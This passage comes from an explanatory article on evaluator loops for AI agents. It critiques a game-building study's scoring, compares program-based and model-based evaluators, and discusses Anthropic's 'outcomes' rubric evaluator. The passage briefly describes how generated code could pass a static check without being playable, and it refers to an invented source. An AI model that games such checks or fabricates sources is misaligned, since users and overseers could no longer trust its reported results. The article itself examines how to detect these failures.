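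Ma and colleagues call this last rule a "hard gate", but it only lowers a broken game's score. A broken game that would have scored 0.6 still gets 0.3, more than a working game that scores 0.25. They also claim that models can't game the technical test because it runs the code, but running the game in a browser is optional. The test that always runs only inspects the code for features such as a game loop and a response to input, and a program can contain both without being playable. The system divides the work sensibly, but the researchers did not compare their scores with human ratings, so they haven't shown that it produces better games.

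The evidence is better for testing the game itself. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a comparison on 100 games built by agents, where people had labelled whether each behaviour worked. Programs that tested the games had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 78.4% for a model that was given videos of them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of working behaviours accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, so an evaluator can't score well by approving everything.

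A model with a rubric judged appearance fairly well. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings of 200 video clips. The survey recommends using programs to check whether a game's rules work and calibrated models to judge its presentation. It also warns against using the loop's own evaluator as the only final judge.

### Loops as a product

In May 2026, Anthropic began offering a ready-made version of the loop, which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* calls "outcomes". The customer only has to write the rubric. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the system supplies the evaluator, which works in a separate conversation and reports which criteria passed and which failed.

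In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give an example in which such an evaluator has more than an opinion to rely on. The generator writes a research brief with sources, the evaluator opens every link and checks every quotation, and the generator revises the brief until it passes. This would probably catch the invented survey of 40 water companies, because the evaluator would find no such source. It would be less reliable at catching a real source that doesn't support the claim, because that still takes judgement.

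MindStudio's *Claude Outcomes Feature Improved PowerPoint Quality 10.1%* reports that Anthropic's internal tests found a 10.1% improvement for presentations and 8.4% for Word documents. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, attributes the whole gain to the separate evaluator. It is hard to tell how much better the documents were for their readers without knowing who scored them, or whether the baseline was allowed the same number of attempts with no feedback.

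Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* suggests a way to check this for products with many users. An evaluator first selects promising versions of a product, and the company then tests them on users. If the evaluator's scores rise but users don't benefit, the evaluator is measuring the wrong thing. The water company could do the same by sending different versions of a notice to different streets and counting the calls from residents who hadn't understood it.
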